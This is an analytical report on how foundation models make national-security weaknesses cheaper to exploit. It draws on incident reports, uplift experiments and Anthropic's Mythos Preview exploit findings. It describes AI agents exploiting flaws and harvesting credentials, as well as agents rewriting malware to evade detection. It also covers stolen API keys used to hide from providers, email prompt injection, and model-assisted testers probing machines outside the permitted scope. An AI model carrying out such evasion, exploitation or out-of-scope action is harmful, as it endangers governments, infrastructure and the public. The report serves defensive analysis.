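# How Foundation Models Make National Security Weaknesses Easier to Exploit

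## What makes a weakness exploitable, and the argument about AI

Governments, armed forces and the companies that run power grids, water systems and banks depend on software and office procedures, and both have flaws. Spies, criminals and hostile states have long looked for those flaws. Finding a flaw in a guarded system and turning it into a working attack took specialists, time and money, which partly held them back. General-purpose AI models now do some of that work. Institutions are also installing such models in their own offices, and the models have flaws of their own. Whether these two developments make a state easier to attack depends largely on how they change the expertise, time and money an attack requires.

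### The vocabulary

A *foundation model* is an AI model that its developer trains on very broad data and that others adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base on which people build particular applications. One example in government use is Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic held back from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, in April 2026 the US National Security Agency had access to it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, did not.

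An *agent* is a model with access to tools that let it carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent asked to mend a tax agency's payment program could edit the program, run the tests and try again when they fail, whereas a plain chatbot could only describe the repair. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. A defence ministry can run such a model on a network with no internet connection, which suits secret work. Its adversaries can run the same model, and the developer cannot take back their copies.

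In security, a *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, a procedure or an organisation that someone could use to cause harm. This definition is deliberately broad, and the glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, likewise covers security procedures and internal controls as well as information systems. Software flaws are the familiar kind. DiMolfetta reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (2026) that flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, could let hackers take control of government web servers without a password. A help desk that resets an official's password for any caller who sounds convincing is also a vulnerability, though a software update can't fix it.

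An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before its maker knows of it or has a fix. The 2025 attacks on SharePoint Server, a Microsoft program that many government offices use to store and share documents, involved both. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero Day* (2025) gives the timeline. In May, contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own demonstrated an exploit that chained two SharePoint vulnerabilities together. Microsoft released an update on 8 July, but it only partly fixed the problem. Attackers then used a variant for which Microsoft had no fix, and on 18 July the security firm Eye Security spotted break-ins on a large scale. Two days later, Microsoft issued an emergency update, at first for only some versions of the program. Owners of servers that attackers had already entered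 had to replace their cryptographic keys as well as install the update, because the attackers had been stealing keys that would be useful in later attacks.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile of nuclear weapons, was among at least 100 victims of the Microsoft SharePoint hack. Cyber Daily reported in *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) that the Energy Department had confirmed the agency's breach.

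A system's *attack surface* is the set of all points where an outsider can try to enter or influence it. NIST's definition also includes points from which an attacker can extract data. If an agency ran its own SharePoint server and left it reachable from the internet, that server was part of the agency's attack surface. CISA advised owners to take affected servers off the public internet until a fix arrived. Disconnecting a server doesn't repair the flaw, but it leaves an outsider with fewer places to try.

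### Weaknesses that exist and weaknesses someone can afford to use

According to the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability does harm only if an attacker is capable of exploiting it and has a path to reach it. Gaining that capability and access takes resources, and the amount differs from one adversary to the next.

A simple inequality makes the point more exact. For a given adversary and a given weakness, let C be the full cost of using it: finding it, building the exploit, reaching the system and staying hidden for long enough. Let B be what the adversary can spend in money, time and skilled people. V is the value of success to that adversary, p the chance of success, and R the retaliation or punishment it expects. The weakness is usable when

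C ≤ B and C + R < pV.

A weakness can therefore remain in a government network for years, known or unknown, while only one intelligence service is able to exploit it. Models can lower C and raise p, but they have no obvious effect on R unless they also make attacks harder to trace.

C can also fall suddenly without any AI, because once one party has developed a working exploit, others can use it with much less effort. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) records that by 22 July 2025 two Chinese state groups were using the SharePoint flaws, as was a third China-based group, which was installing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft wrote of a "rapid adoption of these exploits".

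A weakness is a matter of national security when exploiting it could expose state secrets, hamper a government or its armed forces, or interrupt a service that the population cannot do without. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, counts water, energy, telecommunications and financial systems among these services. Whether a weakness qualifies depends on the possible consequences, and little on how clever or severe the flaw is technically. For example, the same SharePoint flaw mattered more to national security at the agency in charge of nuclear warheads than at a university.

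It also doesn't matter much who owns the faulty system. In November 2026 hackers broke into a server of N-able, a private company whose Mail Assure product filters spam and malware out of email. CISA gave government departments until Thanksgiving to deal with the flaw, as Greig reported in *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform* (2026). The attacker's motive doesn't matter much either, since a gang that shuts down a power supplier for ransom cuts off the same customers as a hostile state would.

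### Two routes from AI to a weaker state

Foundation models can make an institution more vulnerable in two ways. An outsider can use a model to exploit weaknesses the institution already has, or the institution can install a model that becomes a weakness itself. For example, if an agency lets an AI assistant read its incoming email, a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from an employee. Specialists call this *prompt injection*. The agency's old mail program did not have this weakness because it displayed text without acting on it.

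Bommasani and colleagues made nearly the same distinction between misuse, in which people use a model's intended abilities to do harm, and security, in which attackers exploit flaws in the model. The distinction matters in practice because a government can control only its exposure to the model's flaws, by keeping the model away from secret files or not buying it. An agency that has never bought an AI product still faces easier attacks on its old weaknesses.

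The routes can also combine, as when AI agents break in through software that somebody installed to build AI. In November 2026 CISA flagged a zero-day in MONAI Label, which helps people label medical images for training AI. AI agents had used the flaw to gain the highest level of control over a machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

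The idea has developed in public over about five years. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues described both routes in general terms, as risks of a technology that companies were only beginning to deploy widely. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack military systems. By November 2026, GAO could describe actual attacks that involved AI, as well as how defenders use it.

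### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Important institutions have many weaknesses.
2. The cost of attack has protected those institutions.
3. Foundation models lower that cost.
4. Institutions that adopt models add weaknesses.
5. Repair and defence do not speed up as much as attack.

The conclusion is that more adversaries can exploit more weaknesses. Each premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

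The premise that institutions have many weaknesses is the easiest to support. Between 27 October and 26 November 2026, besides the deadlines for PHP and Mail Assure, CISA told federal agencies to deal with two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to office networks (Zorz, *CISA to federal agencies*, 2026). It also set a deadline for a flaw in Node.js, which runs programs on web servers (Rojas, *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*, 2026). Attackers were already using all of these flaws. This list counts faulty products, though, and an agency may own one that outsiders can't reach. DiMolfetta noted that the extent of successful attacks through the PHP flaws remained unclear. A series of thorough searches of important systems, using the best available tools, would refute the premise if it found almost no weaknesses.

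The claim that difficulty protects systems from attack is harder to establish, because it concerns attacks that did not happen. The SharePoint case is some evidence for it. The servers did not become more valuable in July 2025, but they became easier to attack, and both spies and extortionists attacked them. Still, other things may have provided much of the protection. A government may leave a rival's power grid alone because it fears the response, and a thief may see no profit in a town's water pumps. If easy exploits for important systems regularly went unused, motive and deterrence would explain the lack of attacks better than difficulty does, and the premise would fail. It would also fail if attacks had been easy all along. GAO reports thousands of attacks a day on government and private systems, so difficulty can at most have prevented the attacks that needed scarce skill.

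Expert judgement and a growing number of incidents support the claim that models make weaknesses easier to exploit. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI lets attackers scout targets, discover vulnerabilities and manipulate people into giving access in fewer steps and less time. This reduces both the money and the expertise that a sophisticated operation requires, according to the report. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and didn't ask for a second proof of identity.

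The February case is weaker evidence than it looks, because trying stolen passwords on badly protected devices is an old technique and nobody knows how far the same person would have got without AI. The difference between what an attacker achieves with a model and what the same attacker would achieve without one is called *uplift*, and the premise is a claim about uplift. Trials could test it by giving similar attackers the same targets and giving only half the attackers a model. If both groups did equally well, that would refute the premise. So would a finding that models speed up only the steps that were already easy and leave the hard step as hard as before.

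Adopting a model adds weaknesses almost by definition, since a new component that reads outside material is a new point of entry. GAO found that generative AI brings new risks that can expand the attack surface, and the National Academies warn that hurried deployment may create vulnerabilities in systems meant to improve security. But adoption can also remove weaknesses, as when a model replaces an old program full of errors, so the premise has to mean that adoption adds more weaknesses than it removes. Inspections could refute this if they found no more usable weaknesses after adoption than before. So could a design that confined the model so tightly that an attacker who fooled it gained nothing.

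Most of the dispute concerns repair. The National Academies argue that monitoring, checking alerts and installing fixes are harder to speed up than attacks, because they require coordination between teams and careless haste can break the system being protected. The Node.js case fits that description. Rojas reports that the project published its fix on 21 October, and more than two weeks later federal agencies were under orders to install it by 10 November. In the same month, attackers were exploiting flaws in two other products that already had patches, as The Hacker News reported in *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also argues that unreliable models favour attackers, who can better tolerate failure (CNAS, 2025). An attacker can rerun a model that has failed nine times,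 but a defender whose model wrongly disconnects a hospital causes the same disruption an attack might have caused.

There are also reasons not to expect a lag. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers hold the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, examined how AI would alter each, and found the field too varied for a single answer. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term but think defenders may gain the advantage later, given sustained investment. In their view, the premise is true for a period of unknown length.

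Researchers could settle whether the premise is true by measuring the *exposure window*, the time between the first working exploit and an organisation installing the fix. The premise would be false if exposure windows across government shrank as fast as the time attackers need to prepare. The National Academies report that no widely accepted framework exists for tracking AI's effect on cyber capabilities, so for now the premise rests more on what is known about how organisations work than on measurement.

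Cheaper attacks make more weaknesses exploitable in two ways. A large intelligence service could already afford almost any single attack, but lower costs bring C + R below pV for targets that were not worth its experts' time. A small criminal group was limited by its budget, so when C drops below B, it can exploit weaknesses that only a state could exploit before. Forecasts of this second change are common. CSIS, another Washington think tank, expects in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that malicious actors will soon have leading models able to find previously unseen vulnerabilities. In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models capable of overwhelming government and business defences were months away, as Regan reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (2026).

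The argument depends most on the premise about repair, because an adversary cannot use a flaw that its owner fixes in time, however easy the flaw has become to exploit. If adopting models added no weaknesses, the conclusion would still follow, because the old ones would still be easier to attack. If models did not make attacks easier, the argument would cover only the weaknesses that institutions introduce by adopting them, and a cautious agency could avoid many of those by adopting less.

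## How AI models lower the cost of an attack

The cost of an attack, C in the inequality above, has several parts. An attacker needs skill, including knowing what to do when the first attempt fails, as well as hours of labour and tools such as programs that search the internet for badly protected machines. The work also takes calendar time, during which the system's owner may fix the flaw. If the victims speak another language, someone has to write to them convincingly in it. The attacker must also find a way in, stay unnoticed, and accept the risk of arrest or retaliation. Models now do much of the programming, planning and translating, but they help far less with gaining access, staying unnoticed or avoiding punishment.

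### What attackers save

The stolen-password campaign of February 2026, which GAO cites, shows most of these costs in a single case, because the attacker left the working files on a server that anyone could read. Amazon investigators found the server, and AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes what they learned. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which stand between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker looked for devices whose management page was open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. From each device, the attacker copied a configuration file containing more passwords and a map of the network behind it. In several organisations, the attacker also copied the complete database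 of staff accounts and targeted the backup servers, which is often a preparation for ransomware.

AI helped the attacker mostly by supplying tools and labour. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts that scanned for devices, decrypted the configuration files and sorted the stolen passwords. AWS judged that so many custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team, although the code was crude and broke on unusual input. AI did less to make up for the attacker's lack of skill. The models produced step-by-step plans with correct commands, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan or repair an exploit that failed. In their notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures against patched services and closed ports, after which they looked for easier victims.

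The clearest example of AI saving an attacker time is a case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September 2026. An attacker, probably after money, had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents scanned for login credentials, collected thousands belonging to third parties, and dealt with technical problems without an operator. ITPro reports that planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours. This does not include the time spent on the original break-in.

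An attacker working across borders once needed a fluent writer for every country it targeted, but AI models can now do that work too. The same Google research describes an Iran-linked group that used models, including Google's Gemini, to translate material and write deceptive messages in local languages, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

AI models have helped attackers less consistently with secrecy. The FortiGate attacker stored plans and victims' data without encryption on a public server, and no model prevented that. But hiding malware from security software has become easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers the company caught using its Claude models. One group, linked to Russian state espionage, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite it until they no longer did.

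Using a commercial model can increase the risk of being caught, because the provider may notice. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation it describes and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Some attackers avoid this by using stolen API keys, the codes that customers' programs use to log in to an AI service. The key's owner then pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name.

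### When an attack pays

Leaving punishment aside, an attack is profitable when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost, or pV > C. For illustration, suppose a gang has a list of 1,000 small targets, such as town councils and clinics. A successful attack is worth $20,000 and 5% of attempts succeed, so the average attempt brings in $1,000. If each attempt costs $5,000, the gang would lose an average of $4,000 per target, so it attacks none of them. If each attempt costs $200, it would gain an average of $800 per target, or $800,000 across the list, so every target becomes worth attacking even though the councils and clinics have changed nothing.

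The lower price also lets the gang fail more often without losing money. At $5,000 an attempt, it breaks even only if one attack in four succeeds, but at $200, it needs only one in a hundred. Real targets differ in value and difficulty, so in practice a fall in cost would gradually make more of them worth attacking.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, used a similar model to explain why criminals have mostly attacked popular software. In their model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of finding a vulnerability and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so users of obscure programs were fairly safe. Attackers also had to choose between putting a lot of human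 effort into one rich victim and treating millions of poorer victims alike. Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would let attackers tailor attacks to millions of people.

Researchers tested part of this idea on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found about 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 to run. The language model is more profitable if each password is worth more than 40 cents. A model can therefore make an attack more profitable even when it raises the cost, by increasing what the attacker gains.

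In other attacks, the model itself costs almost nothing. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs a ransomware attack from start to finish, with each run costing about $0.70 in computing. The paper notes that gangs had favoured prominent victims, with average payouts above $2 million, and argues that automation would make smaller victims profitable. But the $0.70 does not cover getting into the victim's network or collecting and laundering the ransom. When the model costs so little, these other expenses make up most of C, and cheaper models won't reduce them much further.

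A criminal skips a target only if attacking it would be unprofitable, but a state's intelligence service usually has to skip targets because it runs out of skilled staff before it runs out of money. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that its team has 10,000 skilled hours a year and each target takes 500 hours. The team can attack 20 targets a year, and it will pick the 20 most valuable. If models cut the work to 50 hours per target, the team can attack 200, or attack the first 20 repeatedly. A ministry ranked 150th on the list, which the team previously had no time to attack, would then be within reach.

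The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used Claude to register web addresses, send phishing emails, watch for successful break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and also spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built. A service short of staff hours would be expected to use a model this way. The case is therefore a reason to doubt the view Carlini and colleagues held in May 2025, that models were unlikely to help states much because states already had all the resources they could need. However, it doesn't show how many targets the same people could have handled before they used Claude.

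### Small groups with large operations

If labour becomes cheap, people with small budgets should be able to take on work that used to need a team. In one of several examples in Anthropic's report, a single French-speaking activist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had breached at least 14. The campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on stolen API keys. The activist stole records of party donors and members, combined them with data from older leaks, and built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

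Other cases involved people linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left in the code. In another case, attackers used one token stolen from a developer to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A third operation collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

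Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, goes further, writing that the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers is gone, which the cases don't quite support. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, which is well beyond what the FortiGate attacker managed. The models may explain the difference, or the activist may have been a better hacker to begin with.

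Anthropic also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable ones. In most cases, people still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Anthropic's view of the economics is close to the cost rule. The company says that AI reduces the attacker's costs and leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, which makes marginal targets worth attacking.

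### Measuring uplift

Anthropic looks for uplift, the attacker's gain from having a model, in speed, scale and depth. In the cost rule, uplift can appear as a lower C or a higher p. It is hard to measure from a real incident, which shows only what happened with the model. Nobody saw the French-speaking activist try the same 42 targets without Claude. Adoption figures don't measure uplift either. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", but people can use a tool constantly and gain little from it.

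AI companies therefore rely on indirect measures. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). Most account holders used Claude for preparation, with 69% using it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

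These scores reflect how worrying an account looked to Anthropic and don't directly measure uplift. An account can score highly without having any victims. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how people performed with and without AI at penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The experiment put 40 people in pairs, matched mainly on experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the same network, which had an outer zone facing the internet and internal networks behind it.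 Experts scored each proven weakness from 1 point, if it revealed only minor information, to 8 points, if it gave complete control of a machine.

| Result | With a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants who reached the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
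| Participants who attacked machines outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model scored higher. Each group worked for 160 hours in total. The group without the model broke into the internal networks three times, or once every 53 hours, while the group with it broke in thirteen times, or once every 12 hours. The agent also ran alone for the same length of time and found 22 weaknesses, but it never got into the internal networks, so the deeper break-ins depended on people and the model working together. The highest scorer worked without the model, and the group without it found one critical and ten high-severity weaknesses that the other group missed.

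The experiment did not measure whether a defender would have noticed the intruders. Participants with a model took 505 actions against machines they had no permission to test, compared with 8 in the other group, although four people took most of the 505. A criminal has no permission in the first place, but each unnecessary probe gives a defender another chance to notice the attack, a risk the hourly figures leave out.

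There is much less evidence about beginners. Everyone in the experiment, with or without AI, got into the outer zone, so few can have been complete novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one person with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience, who used an AI security tool on five challenges from a hacking competition. The novice solved four and failed the one that the competition's entrants found hardest. The novice was also the researcher, so this single case is weak evidence.

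*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, 2025) tested 58 people on defensive work. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions, and they showed signs of having learned something when they later worked alone. The study did not test attacks, but if the same holds for them, a model could improve a beginner's own skills as well as help with the attack itself.

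### Would the attackers have succeeded anyway?

The main objection to the incident reports, already raised about the February campaign, is that old techniques were enough against badly protected victims. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the FortiGate devices themselves, and Anthropic says its cases involved familiar methods such as phishing, using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched devices.

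*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection, and its data doesn't come from an AI company. The paper draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. It found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Low-skilled people got little out of AI coding tools because they could already use ready-made scripts or rent a complete criminal service. People who could already program benefited more, mostly by using chatbots to look things up and check for errors. AI had a larger effect on businesses that were already highly automated, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

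If ready-made attacks were already cheap, AI models help attackers less than a comparison with having no tools would suggest. But Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary criminal underground and left out states and serious organised crime. Their paper also came out in March 2026, before much of the activity described in Anthropic's September report.

Still, the objection is stronger against claims about skill than against claims about cost. By the cost rule, cheap labour should matter most for weakly protected targets of little value, because attacks on them are already likely to succeed and the attacker's main problem is their number. Sorting through the configurations of 600 firewalls is tedious, and a person without AI might have stopped after 60. AWS believes that the campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is an expert judgement made without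 a comparison group, but the experiment by Yu and colleagues is consistent with it. Everyone in the experiment got into the outer zone, with or without the model, but the model more than quadrupled the number who got further.

Basic precautions also matter more when attacks are cheap. In the example with 1,000 targets, suppose that requiring a second proof of identity cuts the chance of success from 5% to 0.5%. The average attempt then brings in $100, so even an attack that costs $200 loses money.

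Another problem is that each AI company sees mainly its own users. The FortiGate attacker divided the work between at least two AI services, so no provider could have seen the whole campaign in its own records. Amazon could piece it together only because of the exposed server. This limited view makes the total amount of misuse look smaller than it is, while the habit of publishing the most striking cases makes the typical attacker look more capable. AI companies also have a commercial interest in making their products seem powerful, a point Hughes and colleagues raise about the industry in general. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer sends nothing to any provider, so investigators would learn of the model only from what the attacker left behind, as they did with the FortiGate campaign.

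## Finding flaws in software and encryption

Most of the attackers in these cases used stolen passwords or flaws that were already public. The activist who exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress was an exception. For most attackers, the hardest part of an attack was finding a new flaw in well-tested software and writing an exploit for it. AI models now do much of this work. They also help to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which are far harder to repair than a faulty program.

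### How a model finds a flaw

Software often fails when it receives input its programmers did not expect. FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, had a flaw of this kind for 16 years. The program divides each video frame into numbered pieces and keeps a table of which piece each spot belongs to. One number is used for spots that belong to no piece. Ordinary videos never have enough pieces to reach that number, but somebody could build a file that does. FFmpeg would then treat an empty spot as part of a piece and write data outside the memory it should use.

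Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by *fuzzing*, feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Fuzzing needs no understanding of the code, but a random file is unlikely to meet such an odd condition. A language model works more like a human reviewer, reading the code, looking for assumptions that might fail, and running the program to check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found the FFmpeg flaw this way. Anthropic gave each agent a different file of code to examine, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and had a final agent filter out trivial findings.

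Memory errors like FFmpeg's are easy to confirm because a diagnostic tool reports whenever a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

Logic flaws are harder to find and to confirm. The program runs normally but allows something its designers meant to forbid, so nothing crashes and fuzzing misses the flaw. A model can catch some of these flaws by comparing what the code does with what it appears meant to do. Criminals seem to have used a model this way already. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a zero-day exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, because a developer had written an unsafe exception into the login code. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model, partly because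 their program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit still required a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker, which may have prevented a planned mass attack.

These searches are cheap for a spy agency or a successful gang. Anthropic ran its agents a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, at under $1,000 each. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure, though it excludes the salaries of the people who set up the search and checked the results.

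### From a flaw to an exploit

A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as reading a piece of memory or overwriting it. Modern operating systems make each of these less useful, for example by shuffling the positions of important data so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that leaks memory can reveal those positions, and the attacker can then use the first flaw to gain more privileges. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws in this way to take complete control of a Linux machine. The model wrote some exploits in hours that professional penetration testers said would have taken them weeks.

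*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained the following month that this skill worried Anthropic's researchers more than the discovery of flaws. An owner with a long list of known flaws can put off repairing those that seem too hard to exploit, but this is no longer safe if a model can exploit them.

Models also reduce the value of some protections. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that put a hard barrier in its way. Tedious defences add hours of work to an attack, but models can now do that work with little human effort. A hard barrier still forces the attacker to find another flaw.

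Anthropic's own results show how much the barriers still matter. The Linux exploits worked only for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. It found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not exploit that either. It did succeed against FreeBSD, another operating system, where a 17-year-old flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. The protections that would normally have stopped the attack happened not to apply to the faulty code.

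### Why a fix gives the flaw away

When programmers patch a flaw, anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". With open-source software, the source code of both versions is public. Companies such as Microsoft usually publish only the machine code, but models can reconstruct a readable approximation of the source code from it.

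In a test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The two exploits Anthropic published need a permission that is switched off on most well-protected machines. Criminals have since automated the whole process, from reading a fix to attacking owners who have not installed it.

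A published fix therefore starts a race between attackers and owners. Suppose the fix comes out on day 0, the first working exploit appears on day E, and an agency installs the fix on day P. The agency's exposure window is P − E days, or zero if it installs the fix before the exploit appears.

| First working exploit | Agency installs the fix | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 days |
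| Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days |
| Day 1 | Day 11 | 10 days |
| 15 days before the fix | Day 30 | 45 days |

If models cut the time to an exploit from 20 days to one, an agency that always patches in 30 days would be exposed for 29 days instead of 10. To get back to 10 days, it would have to patch on day 11. The last row shows a zero-day, where attackers have a head start, so even instant patching would leave 15 days of exposure.

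Judging by this arithmetic, official patching deadlines are too long to be safe. US federal agencies had 20 days to install the Node.js fix of October 2026. If an exploit was available on day 1, an agency that used all 20 days would have been exposed for 19 of them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours and to make fewer systems reachable from the internet. Having fewer reachable systems helps even against zero-days.

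### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a technical report and a 244-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card without putting the model on sale.

Anthropic's central claim was that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company said it had identified thousands of other flaws that it considered severe. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning,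 so other developers' coding models would probably acquire it too.

Two tests compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. In the first, the models tried to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 gained control of none.

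### What survives the criticism

Critics pointed out that the Firefox exploits did not work against Firefox itself, only against an imitation of the browser with fewer protections. The technical report supports this. It counts exploits against the JavaScript engine, which a real browser confines in a *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to contain the damage. An attacker would also have to break out of the sandbox to take over a visitor's computer.

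The criticism is right about this test but does not apply to the exploits that the report describes individually, including browser exploits that escaped the sandbox. Anthropic says it ran all of these exploits with every defence switched on. Outsiders couldn't check them in April because the makers had not yet repaired the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic instead published a *hash* of each report, a digital fingerprint that lets readers confirm later that nobody has altered the document. A hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the exploit works.

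The 181 successes were also less varied than they may appear. Anthropic acknowledged that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". It put the success rate at 72.4%, which matches 181 successes in 250 attempts, but the rate falls below 5% without those two flaws. One critic interpreted the figures as showing that Sonnet 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on the remaining flaws. Critics added that Opus 4.6 had originally found the Firefox flaws, which the technical report also states.

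The test therefore shows that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit two promising flaws that Opus 4.6 had found but could almost never exploit. It is poor evidence about harder flaws. The evidence for a broader ability comes from the ten open-source programs and the more than 20 exploits from the list of Linux flaws, neither of which depends on the Firefox bugs.

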